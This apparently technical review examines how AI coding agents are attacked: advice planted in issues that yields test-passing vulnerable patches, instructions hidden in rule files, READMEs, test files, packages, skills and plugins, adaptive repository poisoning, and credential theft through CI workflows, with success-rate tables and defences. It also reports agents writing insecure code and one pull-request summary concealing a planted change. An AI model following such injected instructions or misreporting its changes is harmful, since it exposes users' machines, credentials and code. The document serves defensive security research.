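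Such a rule would also slow down legitimate repairs, an effect worth measuring. *RepoGuardBench*, a benchmark for small open-weight coding models, scores both repair and resistance to injection. It has 80 synthetic tasks and 14 hand-picked ones, uses harmless stand-ins for the attacker's goals, and compares eight lightweight defences. A defence that made the agent discard every suggestion in an issue would score badly on repair.

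Approval also depends on what the person sees. A maintainer asked to approve a new translation package for Trail of Bits' website would probably have said yes, because the site needed one to support Spanish and French. The maintainer could not have told from the package's name that one of the project's dependencies now came from the attacker's address. Promptfoo therefore advises that approval requests show the actual command, its destination, the files it affects and where the idea for it came from.

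## Patches that pass the tests and still contain a vulnerability

An attacker can use an issue to trick an agent into installing a hostile package, which does its damage while the agent is working. The attacker can also try to get a vulnerability into the patch itself. That vulnerability does no harm during the run and reaches users only after a maintainer merges the patch.

The hidden tests cover the requested change and the old behaviour, so they catch a security flaw only if a developer wrote a test for it. Django has one such test, which counts calls to the password hasher, but plenty of code has no similar test.

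Suppose an invented website lets people download their own reports, and an issue complains that it crashes when a report doesn't exist. An agent replaces the first version of this function with the second:

```python
# before
def download(user, report_id):
    report = reports[report_id]     # crashes if there is no such report
    if report.owner != user:
        return "Not allowed"
    return report.text

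# after
def download(user, report_id):
    report = reports.get(report_id)
    if report is None:
        return "Not found"
    return report.text
```

The hidden tests cover requests for a missing report and for a report the user owns, and both pass. No test has one user request another's report, so the missing ownership check goes undetected. The benchmark counts the issue as resolved, even though any user can now read every report.

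In *When "Correct" Is Not Safe*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2026) call a patch functionally correct yet vulnerable (FCV) if it resolves the issue and passes all the tests but introduces at least one weakness listed in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws.

### FCV-Attack

In a 2025 preprint, Peng and colleagues added a few lines of advice to the end of real SWE-bench issues to test whether an outsider could cause such patches on purpose. The advice recommends an insecure way of writing the code and gives an ordinary engineering reason for it. The attacker can post text in the issue but has no other access, and gets only one try. Peng and colleagues also consider a well-meaning developer who copies the advice from a poisoned tutorial, in which case the agent receives the same text.

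They tested 12 pairs of agent and model: mini-SWE-agent, SWE-agent and OpenHands, each with Qwen3-Coder, Kimi K2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4. For each pair they kept only the instances from SWE-bench Verified that it had resolved without an attack, which left between 54 and 328. An attack succeeded if the new patch passed every hidden test and contained the weakness that the advice recommended. So

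attack success rate = share of patches that pass × share of passing patches with the weakness

For Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent, with advice that leads to private data in log files, this is 91.5% × 61.5% = 56.3%, or 40 of 71 instances. No other pair had a higher rate for any weakness. The scaffold columns below are averages over the four models:

| Weakness | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent | OpenHands | Highest pair |
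|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private data in accessible files, here logs (CWE-538) | 32.7% | 42.6% | 35.2% | 56.3% |
| Unfiltered user text in web pages (CWE-79) | 4.0% | 9.6% | 2.8% | 27.4% |
| User input run as code (CWE-94) | 4.1% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 13.8% |
| User input inserted into database commands (CWE-89) | 0.8% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 2.8% |

Peng and colleagues attribute the high rate for logging to how ordinary it is. Agents often add log messages when they debug, whereas models have learned to avoid running user input as code. A log message also doesn't change a function's result, so it is unlikely to make a test fail.

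They tried six more weaknesses with mini-SWE-agent and two of the models, and none had a success rate above 7.7%. One of the six, CWE-200, is also a kind of information exposure, but its rate was only 1.3%. As with the unsafe actions in IssueTrojanBench, success seems to depend more on how ordinary the suggested step looks than on how much harm it does.

The scaffold averages don't support a ranking. Kimi K2 was most vulnerable to the logging advice in mini-SWE-agent (38.9%) and least vulnerable in SWE-agent (21.2%), and each model-scaffold pair had its own set of instances. Peng and colleagues also suggest that models that follow instructions better are easier to attack, since Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 mini had the highest averages. Sonnet 4 fits this only partly, because it followed the logging advice in more than half of the instances in every scaffold but never produced the web-page flaw.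 All four models are from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

Without an attack, between 0% and 6.0% of each pair's passing patches contained one of the four weaknesses. For Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent, one of the 71 patches written without an attack (1.4%) had the logging weakness, compared with 40 under attack. The paper gives the same pair an overall rate of 0.9% without an attack, which must be a mistake because it is lower than the rate for logging alone. The paper also reports a looser attack success rate of up to 62.9%, which counts any of the four weaknesses, even if the attacker suggested a different one.

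### Who decided that a patch was vulnerable

Peng and colleagues used Qwen3-Coder, one of the four models under test, to judge whether the patch contained the weakness. They gave it the official definition of the weakness, the patch and some of the surrounding code. They did not try to exploit the flaw.

This matters most for logging. Logging a value is a leak only if the value is private and the wrong people can read the log. In SymPy, the algebra project, the value might be an equation. The jump from one patch to 40 is strong evidence that the agent followed the advice, but weaker evidence that 40 patches would have exposed anything private.

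*Red Teaming Program Repair Agents* (2025), a parallel study on SWE-bench Lite, uses a different definition and counts a patch as vulnerable only if other code calls the function that contains the flaw. *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) provides a larger set of attacks, with 750 adversarial issues built from 150 instances of SWE-bench Verified.

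### The claim about internal state

Peng and colleagues also tested whether the advice works by misdirecting the agent's search. They recorded clean runs up to just before the first edit. Then they added the advice to the issue, replayed the clean searches and reasoning after it, and let the model write the patch.

The attack still worked. With Kimi K2 in mini-SWE-agent, the logging attack succeeded in 47.5% of the replayed runs and 54.2% of the normal ones. With Qwen3-Coder the replayed runs did slightly worse for the defender, at 25.0% against 19.0%. (These rates differ from those in the main test and seem to come from smaller sets of instances.)

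Peng and colleagues conclude that the malicious advice contaminates the model's internal state. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results in a key-value cache and uses them to generate more text. They argue that the advice enters this cache along with the bug report and influences the patch, even though every step in between looks clean.

The experiment supports the simpler statement that the model could follow the advice when it wrote the patch, because the advice was still in the prompt. The cache holds the results of processing that text, so clearing the cache would change nothing if the model then processed the same prompt again. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not trace the model's internal representations.

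They conclude that watching an agent's behaviour is not enough. This is true of the searches and commands before the edit, since a monitor that checked only those would have found nothing wrong in the replayed runs. But the patch is also part of the agent's behaviour, and the flaw is visible in its code.

### Insecure code without an attacker

Agents also write insecure code when nobody is trying to trick them. How often they do so depends heavily on the tasks and on the method of looking for flaws:

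| Source | Tasks | Method | Insecure results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Verified instances that the agent resolved | A model reads each patch | 0% to 6.0% of passing patches |
| Sajadi and colleagues | SWE-bench's 2,294 instances | Static analysis, then a person | 0.1% to 0.5% of instances |
| Zhao and colleagues | 186 features that developers once wrote insecurely | Security tests | 59% to 86% of working solutions |

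Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025), in *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?*, examined published patches from four agents, whether or not the patches passed the tests. They confirmed new vulnerabilities in 11 instances for OpenHands, four for SWE-agent, three for AutoCodeRover and two for HoneyComb, compared with two for the human developers' patches. Their method was strict, so these counts are minimums, but they suggest that an ordinary bug fix seldom gives an agent a chance to create a serious flaw.

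In one example, OpenHands was asked to fix an issue in which Django generated invalid database commands when it validated a form. The developers had fixed it by removing the sorting instruction that caused the error. OpenHands instead bypassed Django's database layer and built the command by hand, inserting field names directly into it, which made SQL injection possible.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built their benchmark, SusVibes, from features that developers had first written insecurely and later repaired. They removed each feature from its project, asked an agent to write it from a description that didn't mention security, and ran both functional and security tests. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the most working features, 57.0%, but only 11.8% of all its solutions also passed the security tests, so 79.3% of the working ones were insecure. That figure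 shouldn't be applied to everything an agent writes, because the benchmark only includes features that human developers had also got wrong at first.

One of these features was the Django function that compares a password with the stored hash. The agent's version returned immediately when an account had no usable password, without running the hasher. The function worked, but it created the kind of timing leak that Augustin had considered before he proposed his shortcut.

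Newer models do better on such tasks but still produce far more working solutions than secure ones. The security company Endor Labs runs a leaderboard based on SusVibes. Its *AI code security benchmark* reports that in the company's own test, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 produced working solutions for 55.3% of tasks and solutions that were also secure for 7.8%. Hyrax (2026), another vendor, reports that the best combination on the leaderboard in June, GPT-5.5 in Cursor, reached 84.9% and 24.0%. The secure share of working solutions thus doubled, from 14% to 28%. However, the scaffolds differ, and Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* advises allowing for an error of two to three points in each score.

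An agent can also reproduce vulnerabilities from the project it is working on. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, asked agents to fill in the same missing code in real C and C++ projects, and varied only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. All five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote less secure code when the similar code was insecure. The average difference was 35.4 percentage points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's share of secure solutions fell from 91% to 42%. In tasks where the agent did not need to use the neighbouring code, having insecure code there lowered the score by only 3.4 points compared with having none.

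A vulnerable patch therefore does not prove that an attack occurred. To measure an attack's effect, a tester has to run the same agent on the same instances with and without the attacker's text, as Peng and colleagues did.

### Asking for secure code

Telling the agent to be careful is the easiest remedy, but it helps only a little. When Peng and colleagues added such an instruction to the system prompt, the logging attack's success rate fell from 54.2% to 43.3% with Kimi K2 and from 19.0% to 17.9% with Qwen3-Coder. Sun and colleagues found that a general security hint reduced the copying of flaws but did not stop it.

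More specific security advice can lead the agent to produce fewer working solutions. When Zhao and colleagues had the agent list the likely weaknesses before it wrote any code, secure solutions rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but working solutions fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. Telling the agent exactly which weakness to avoid caused a smaller drop, with 15.1% secure and 55.4% working. Tests that checked only security would not have detected either drop.

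### Adding security checks to the grader

Besides the resolved rate, a benchmark could report the share of instances in which the patch passes both the hidden tests and a set of security tests. SusVibes shows that this is feasible but takes a lot of manual work. Its security tests came from the developers' later fixes, and some would have rejected secure solutions that differed from the developers' own, so people had to check every test and rewrite the ones that were too narrow.

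Security tests also look for flaws that somebody has anticipated. In FCV-Attack the flaw is unrelated to the reported bug, so a test written for that bug would probably miss it. Broader tests can help. Sun and colleagues test for unauthorised file access by planting a marker file outside the permitted folder and checking whether the program can be made to reveal it. A grader could similarly put a fake password in its test inputs and then search the logs for it.

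Passing a single security test is weak evidence of a sound repair. In SEC-bench, a set of 300 vulnerability repair tasks, the agent receives an input that triggers the flaw. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the tasks. *PatchBench* (2026) warns that a passing patch may only suppress the crash from that input, or may break something else, and that the agent may have memorised the developers' fix. Compagna (2026), in *Recall not reasoning*, reports that remembered patches, along with files left in the workspace, also inflated some of Endor Labs' scores on SusVibes.

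Static analysis, which searches code for suspicious patterns without running it, needs no new test for each instance. A grader can run it before and after the patch and keep only the new alerts. But most alerts are false. Sajadi and colleagues ran three tools on SWE-agent's patches and got 1,057 new alerts. Only 54 remained after they required two tools to flag the same file, and a person confirmed four. Requiring agreement can also discard a real flaw that only one tool detects. A missing ownership check like the one in the report example may match no pattern, because the code that remains is ordinary.

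*SecureVibeBench* (2025) labels a working patch "vulnerable" only if a test confirms the known flaw, and "suspicious" if static analysis raises a new alert. A benchmark could publish both counts and have people examine the suspicious patches, so that an agent doesn't fail because of a false alarm.

### What a reviewer can miss

Agents can also review patches. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to look for bugs in vulnerable code the agents had just written, the agents found the flaw in 69.9% of cases. A second look is therefore worthwhile, but it misses about three flaws in ten. Finding a flaw and fully repairing it is harder. In *SecProbe* (2026), no combination of model and scaffold did both in more than 30% of runs on 353 tasks, though many made partial progress.

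Human reviewers need patches short enough to read. In one Django instance, OpenHands produced a patch of more than 500,000 lines, and three instances with sprawling patches like this contained 35 of OpenHands's 44 confirmed vulnerabilities. In every system that Sajadi and colleagues examined, the vulnerable patches changed more files on average than the other patches, although some of these averages cover only two to four patches. A maintainer could reasonably send back any patch that changes far more files than the bug seems to require.

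A reviewer who compares an FCV-Attack patch with the issue will find that the issue asked for the insecure line, so it is better to ask whether the repair needs that line. A grader could test this by deleting the line and rerunning the hidden tests. If they still pass, someone should find out why the line is there. This test would expose an unnecessary log message, but it would miss the ownership check in the report example, where the patch introduced the vulnerability by removing code.

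## Instructions placed in repository files, dependencies and tool output

An issue contains only text, so an attacker who writes one has to get the model to act on it. Much of the rest of a project is code, and if an attacker changes a test file, the agent can do the damage just by running the tests, as could a developer who ran them by hand. Even a model that ignores every injected instruction may still run a malicious script. Published attack success rates cover both kinds of attack.

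### Instruction and rule files

The agent usually reads the project's instruction file first, and a contributor or a stranger may have written that file. Codex gives it the same rank as the user's request, so an instruction planted there has more authority than one planted in a file the agent opens later.

*Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined eight coding agents, which it left unnamed because the problems were still being disclosed to the vendors. All eight added rule files from the project folder to the prompt, seven of them without telling the user. The researchers found 15 security issues. By combining some of them, they could run any command through five of the agents and steal files from anywhere on the machine through four, in both cases without the user's approval. The study shows that these attacks were possible in 2025 but doesn't measure how often they would succeed.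 Because the agents are unnamed, readers can't check which ones the vendors have since fixed.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, did measure how often such attacks work. They took five rule files from a popular public collection, added one of 314 malicious instructions at a time, and had Cursor or GitHub Copilot refactor a small project. Both editors could run commands without asking. In Cursor's automatic mode, which chooses the model itself, the attacks succeeded in 66.9% to 84.1% of runs, depending on the project. On one TypeScript project they also compared editors and models:

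| Editor | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen by Cursor | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Gemini was more vulnerable than the other named model in Cursor but less vulnerable in Copilot, so these results don't show which model is more vulnerable overall.

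An attack could count as successful even if the agent carried out only part of the attacker's command. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, the agent had done everything the attacker wanted in 89.6% of the successful attacks. At that proportion, the top success rate would fall from 84% to about 75%.

Liu and colleagues also varied the wording for 20 of the instructions. Changing the user's request made little difference: 15 to 19 attacks succeeded each time. But when they removed most of the text that justified the command or gave it priority, at most one attack in 20 succeeded. In IssueTrojanBench, moving, translating or hiding an instruction hardly mattered, but those changes left the attacker's reason for the step in place. Both results suggest that the model acts when the step seems to belong to its work.

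All the models in this test now have successors, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. The design weakness remains because scaffolds still load these files as guidance. Backslash Security advises organisations to audit instruction files as they would a Makefile (a file of build commands). It also advises them never to run Codex unattended on a repository they did not write, which, taken literally, would rule out running SWE-bench.

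### README files and set-up text

A README enters the prompt like any other file, when the agent opens it, and has no special rank there. But its purpose is to show newcomers which commands to run, so a user who asks an agent to set up a project has more or less told it to follow the README.

Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* describes a demonstration by 0DIN, a security research group at Mozilla. The repository's README contains ordinary set-up steps. When the agent first uses one of the project's packages, the package fails with an error message containing an instruction to run another command. That command fetches the attacker's program from outside the repository, so someone who reviewed the repository beforehand would not find it. Running the command gives the attacker control of the machine, with the developer's permissions.

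0DIN reports no success rate. It recommends that agents show the user what a command will actually execute, which would help here because the command itself looks harmless.

README text can also mislead an agent looking for attacks. According to AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, such text led both Claude Code and Codex to run a hostile program during a security review. Both were running in modes where an AI classifier decides which commands need a person's approval.

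### Code comments and tests

A source code comment has no more formal authority than a README, but in IssueTrojanBench, instructions injected into comments worked as often as those in the main text of the issue. A test file can do harm even if the model doesn't follow any instructions in it, because its code runs with the agent's permissions when the agent runs the tests.

In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how the user's request affects this risk. In 20 real open-source projects, they planted code that sends a system file to a server when it runs. The code was in a configuration file when the user asked the agent to set up the project, and in a test file for the other three requests. The agents could run commands without approval, and an attack counted as successful if the server received the file.

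These are the success rates with the plainest wording of each request and no added skills or rules:

| Request | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Codex, GPT-5.5 | OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the project | 31.0% | 25.0% | 17.1% | 5.6% |
| Run the tests | 51.3% | 45.0% | 11.8% | 12.5% |
| Fix a bug | 5.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| Add a feature | 10.0% | 17.5% | 5.6% | 2.6% |

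Most of these rates come from about 40 runs, so small differences mean little. The 5.0% for Codex represents two runs and the 11.8% for OpenCode represents four. Zhu and colleagues also tried three other wordings of each request. With all four wordings combined, the rate for running tests with GPT-5.4 was 44.7% in Codex and 13.1% in OpenCode, and the rate for fixing bugs in Codex was 4.4%. The main differences are therefore too large to be due to chance.

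Codex sent the file about ten times as often when asked to run the tests as when asked to fix a bug, although the poisoned code was in a test file both times. It rarely noticed the attack in either case. With the plainest wording, it raised an alert in 10.3% of the test-running tasks and 2.5% of the bug-fixing tasks. Most attacks during bug fixing therefore failed without a warning, probably because Codex never ran the poisoned file. An agent that fixes a bug may run only the tests near its change. If AGENTS.md told it to run the full suite before finishing, I would expect it to send the file more often, at a rate closer to that of the test-running tasks.

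How often the agent notices an attack also depends on the task. In the Codex runs where GPT-5.4 had read the poisoned file, it raised an alert 35.7% of the time during set-up and 11.3% when running tests. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model treats configuration as something to audit and test code as something to run. In axios, a JavaScript library for web requests, Codex flagged the code planted in the configuration file before running it. When the code was in a test file instead, Codex ran it and went on fixing and rerunning the tests.

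### Whether OpenCode is safer than Codex

On running the tests, OpenCode raised an alert in only 2.9% of runs, compared with 10.3% for Codex, so it did not avoid the attacks by noticing them more often. The large gap between the two agents on this measure does not by itself show that OpenCode protects its users better.

OpenCode may simply have done less. Across all four requests, it completed the user's task in 20.6% of runs, compared with 36.8% for Codex. An agent that stops early runs less code, including less of the attacker's. It is unclear how much of the gap this explains, because the completion figures are questionable. In the same table, Claude Code completed none of its tasks in 610 runs, which is hard to believe, and in another table Codex has a completion rate of 64.3% for what seem to be the same runs.

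Zhu and colleagues also say that running tests was the riskiest request in every agent. Their results clearly support this for Codex, but in OpenCode, set-up was riskier with the plainest wording, and the two requests were less than a point apart when all wordings were combined.

The user's wording had a smaller effect. Across all Codex runs with GPT-5.4, very short and vague requests reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 20.5%. The paper attributes this drop to more thorough exploration in one place and to less thorough exploration in another. Its worked example supports the second explanation, because Codex made 37 tool calls with the short request instead of 52, and ran two test commands instead of six. Vague requests are a poor defence, since they also reduced the share of completed tasks from 62.3% to 54.7%.

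Adding security rules to ordinary skills helped Codex notice attacks more than it helped prevent them. Alerts rose from 10.1% to 14.8%, while successful attacks fell from 25.5% to 22.3%, a drop that could be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues found that the warning often came after the planted code had already run.

The study covers one kind of harm, tests only unattended agents, and has no human comparison. A developer who started the full test suite without reading it would run the planted code almost every time, so even Codex's 51.3% doesn't show that it is more dangerous than a hurried developer.

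### Poisoned code that an attacker adapts to the agent

Zhu and colleagues planted much the same simple code everywhere. *Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) tested a more persistent attacker. Its program looks for code that the agent will run during its task, hides something harmful there and tries it on the target agent. If the agent notices, the program revises the disguise and tries again.

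They ran it against four agents with four goals, for a total of 536 attempts to poison a repository. It succeeded in 384:

| Agent | Model | Steal data | Destroy files | Alter security values | Plant a backdoor | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's agent | V4-Flash | 76% | 44% | 85% | 94% | 75.0% |
| OpenClaw | GLM-5.2 | 61% | 45% | 94% | 91% | 73.8% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 45% | 85% | 65% | 97% | 73.1% |
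| Claude Code | Opus 4.8 | 41% | 44% | 74% | 100% | 64.7% |

These percentages don't give the risk of a single run, because the 384 successes took 3,855 trials, about ten for each success. Most of the success came from adapting the attacks. Against DeepSeek's agent, an attack that used a single disguise in a random place stole data from 2.9% of the repositories and destroyed files in none. Still, a real attacker could adapt in the same way, because anyone can get access to Codex or Claude Code and practise privately before publishing the repository.

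Yang and colleagues then replayed the 384 poisoned repositories with other models and in other scaffolds. The average attack success rate changed by 22 to 31 percentage points when they switched models within a scaffold, but by at most 9.1 points when they kept the model and switched scaffolds. Opus 4.8's rate was between 27.6% and 29.4% in every scaffold, while the rates for GLM-5.2 and V4-Flash stayed above 49%. The researchers therefore advise developers to choose a model for its safety first, then a scaffold for its tools.

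IssueTrojanBench also found that each model did about equally badly in every agent that ran it. But GPT-5.4 did very differently in Codex and OpenCode, and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by more than 35 points between Cursor and Copilot. One possible explanation is that the scaffold affects which files the agent opens and runs, while the model affects whether the agent treats their contents as suspicious. Yang and colleagues placed their code where an agent would have to run it to do its task, so the scaffold would matter less. They did not test OpenCode, so their results don't show whether it is an exception.

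Newer models are not reliably safer. The average attack success rate fell from 55.7% for GLM-5.2 to 28.4% for GLM-5.3, but DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than V4-Flash. Even Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, which had one of the lowest rates in the replay, was fooled by 25.5% of the poisoned repositories. However, the replay included only repositories that had already fooled at least one agent.

### Installed packages

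Installing a package can run its code before the model reads any of it, so the package's maintainer, or someone who has stolen the maintainer's account, doesn't need any authority in the prompt.

In an NVIDIA test, Cursor blocked a malicious command in the text of a GitHub issue but installed a hostile Python package from a pull request. The package's hidden code ran during installation.

Packages can also contain text meant for the model. In May 2026, the maintainer of jqwik, a testing library for Java, added an undisclosed instruction telling coding agents to delete the library's tests and code. AI Now Institute reports that Claude Code noticed the instruction and stopped, but other agents did not. Checking who wrote the instruction would not have helped, because the maintainer was entitled to add text to the package.

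NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, describes a demonstration in which a hostile package planted an instruction file. A user asked Codex to change the greeting in a small program. Building the program ran the package, which created an AGENTS.md file. Codex followed that file and added a five-minute delay, but in the code that NVIDIA published, the greeting is unchanged. The pull request's summary mentioned only the change that the user had requested, partly because a comment in the code steered the model that wrote the summary.

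NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI in July 2025. OpenAI replied in August that the attack does not significantly increase risk beyond what a compromised dependency already poses, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA's public account, dated April 2026 on its *AI Red Team* page, calls the reply fair but argues that agents add a new dimension to the old risk.

OpenAI is right that the package gains no new permissions. It was already running code on the machine, so it could have added the delay itself or stolen any file it could access. A developer who keeps malicious packages out also prevents this attack.

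But the instruction file makes the attack easier to hide and adapt. The agent may notice and mention an edit the package makes directly to the program, but if the agent makes the edit itself, it describes the change in a way that fits the user's request. The attacker also doesn't need to know the project in advance, because they can state a goal in the file and leave the model to work out the code. If someone commits the new AGENTS.md, it can keep influencing agents after the maintainers have removed the package.

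NVIDIA reports one demonstration and no success rate. Anyone who read the changed lines instead of the summary would have seen the delay. According to its 2026 documentation, Codex loads instruction files before it starts work, so a file created during a run would normally take effect in the next run, unless the agent opened it. The finding is a good reason to use protected paths, which stop commands from writing to instruction files, and to show reviewers every change to those files. It doesn't show that a hostile package is much more dangerous with an agent than without one.

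### Command output and external tools

Codex labels command output as tool output rather than a user request, but the agent still has to rely on error messages to fix anything. 0DIN's demonstration depended on this. *RepoGuardBench* covers test logs, which pose the same problem.

File names can carry instructions too. Lee and colleagues found that three of their eight agents put a listing of the project's folders into every prompt. A component from another project could therefore influence these agents through a file name, even if neither the user nor the agent opened the file. The other five agents read file names only when they listed a folder.

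Tool descriptions supplied by an MCP server give an attacker more influence over an agent. All eight agents in *Takedown* accepted these descriptions without notifying the user, and the text affected an agent even if it never called the tool. However, the user has to connect to the hostile server first, so this attack is harder to start than one through a web page.

Seven of the eight agents also had built-in tools that could fetch strangers' text from the web or GitHub. These agents at least gave the user a chance to see the text, but that helps only if the user reads it before the agent acts.

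### Skills and plugins

A skill is meant to instruct the model, so an attacker who publishes one doesn't have to make data look like instructions. Plugins make skills easier to distribute by packaging them with MCP server settings. In August 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and three other companies published a common format for these packages.

Daniel Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) reports another team's test of 2,826 malicious skill files. The attacks succeeded in 95.5% to 96.1% of cases on Gemini CLI and 71.6% to 74.0% on Qwen Code. Liu and colleagues' study of rule files also had 2,826 test runs, and both studies sorted their attacks into 11 categories. The skill files may therefore contain the same 314 instructions as the rule files. If so, the new rates show that those attacks also work in skill files, but are little evidence about other attacks.

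After reviewing a plugin, a user can pin it, which tells the agent to keep using that version. The security company AIR found a flaw in this protection and named it Plugin4Shell. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version but did not check that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could deliver different code, and in Claude Code and Codex this could happen during an automatic update. This is an ordinary software flaw, so making the model better at recognising injected instructions would not fix it.

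Control of a skill is not hard to get. AIR counted 925 that someone had taken over from their original maintainers, and these had reached 134,000 agents.

Anthropic fixed the Plugin4Shell flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Google had retired Gemini CLI and did not plan a fix. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot by September 2026. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub said its site blocks the misleading version names the attack needs. The researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins from other sites.

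## Instructions that spread through automated workflows and between agents

Continuous integration (CI) workflows are jobs that a code-hosting service runs automatically. On GitHub, each workflow is a file in the repository that lists its triggering events, such as a new issue, a comment or a pull request. While a developer who runs Codex on a laptop decides when it starts and can stop it, a stranger can start an agent in a CI workflow by opening an issue, and nobody is watching if it runs an odd command.

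Projects use agents in these jobs to label issues, find duplicates and review pull requests. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026, GitHub's code search returned about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 that refer to Google's Gemini CLI Action.

The job also needs credentials. It usually holds a repository token, which may let it post comments or change code, and the API key billed for model use.

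### From the trigger to a credential

Suppose Django had a workflow that labels new issues. In simplified form, the file might look like this:

```yaml
when: someone opens an issue        # 1. trigger
token: read code, write comments    # 2. permissions
steps:
  - copy the repository             # 3. checkout
  - run the agent                   # 4. model and tools
      tools: shell, file reader
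      secret: API key for the model
      prompt: label this issue + title + text
```

GitHub starts a temporary machine, called a runner, and copies the repository onto it. By default, the checkout step also saves the job's token in a file on the runner so that later steps can use it. The workflow then puts the stranger's title and text into the agent's prompt.

If the model follows an instruction in that text, it may be able to use its shell to read the saved token or find the API key in the memory of a running program. The agent can then post the stolen key in a public comment, so the attacker doesn't need a server to receive it. Anyone can write such text, so an outsider could obtain credentials that only the maintainers should control.

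Changing any of the numbered lines can break this path. If only maintainers can trigger the job, the stranger's issue never reaches the model. Making the token read-only limits what a thief can do with it, but doesn't protect the API key.

### Eleven attacks on live workflows

GitInject tests such attacks on GitHub itself. For each run, it creates a new repository, installs a workflow, submits the attack, checks the result once the job finishes, and deletes the repository. Isbarov and colleagues owned every repository and paid for every run. Where possible, GitInject checked for a concrete effect, such as a token in a comment. For attacks meant to mislead a code reviewer, a model judged the review and the researchers checked its verdict.

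They also compared these results with three benchmarks that simulate an agent's tools. Of 69 combinations of attack, model and task, 14 succeeded on GitHub. AgentDojo predicted four of the 14, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted none, largely because a simulated shell has no saved token to steal. Live tests also ruled out some attacks. One that moved a project's release tag worked five times from the owner's account, but the workflow never ran when an outsider submitted the same change.

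The main test covered eleven attacks and workflows for the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline. In 15 of the 23 pairings of attack and workflow, the attack succeeded with at least one model. The successes included five of ten attempts to steal credentials and five of six attempts to corrupt a review.

The channel an attacker used to deliver instructions made a large difference. An attacker can write instructions in a pull request's description or add an instruction file such as AGENTS.md to its changes. In the second case, the workflow copies the file to the runner, and the scaffold loads it as project guidance before the agent reviews the changes, even though the maintainers haven't accepted the file.

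| Model | Successful attacks in pull request or issue text | Successful attacks in an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same results as Sonnet 4.5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same results as Gemini 3 Flash. Each attack had the same outcome in all five of its runs on GitHub, but Isbarov and colleagues calculate that five failures in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%.

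In one attack, the pull request added a security module with a timing leak, the kind of flaw that Django's extra call to the password hasher is meant to prevent. It also added an instruction file stating that such code was outside the reviewer's scope. Claude reported the flaw when the file was absent, but mentioned only problems unrelated to security when it was present.

Isbarov and colleagues conclude that every provider was vulnerable to at least one serious attack. This is true of the configurations they tested, but for Anthropic and OpenAI the conclusion depends mostly on results from older models. GPT-5.4 resisted all four attacks it faced. Opus 4.7 was vulnerable only to one that runs up the owner's bill with an extremely long pull request description, at $1.11 per pull request. Newer models are not consistently safer, though, since Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview followed both instruction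 files.

The results also depend on the trigger. GitHub normally withholds a project's secrets from jobs started by a pull request from a fork, which is a copy of the repository under another account. Isbarov and colleagues therefore switched the Gemini workflow to a trigger that makes the secrets available, an option Google documents with a security warning. The Claude and Codex workflows kept the normal trigger. Both need an API key, so a real project would probably have to relax the restriction on secrets before a stranger's pull request could start either agent.

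Two of the Claude Code attacks also worked through instruction files on GitLab and Hugging Face, in all five runs on each site. On Hugging Face, stealing a token through the pull request's description also worked in all five runs, though the same text failed on the other two sites. Isbarov and colleagues suspect that the Hugging Face agent gave the description the same priority as the instruction file, but they didn't examine its prompt.

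### Settings that stopped the attacks

The researchers then tried several defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. They also gave the agents five ordinary review tasks to see what each defence would cost:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Checkout doesn't save the token | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Fewer tools for the agent | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
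| No Markdown files in the checkout | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
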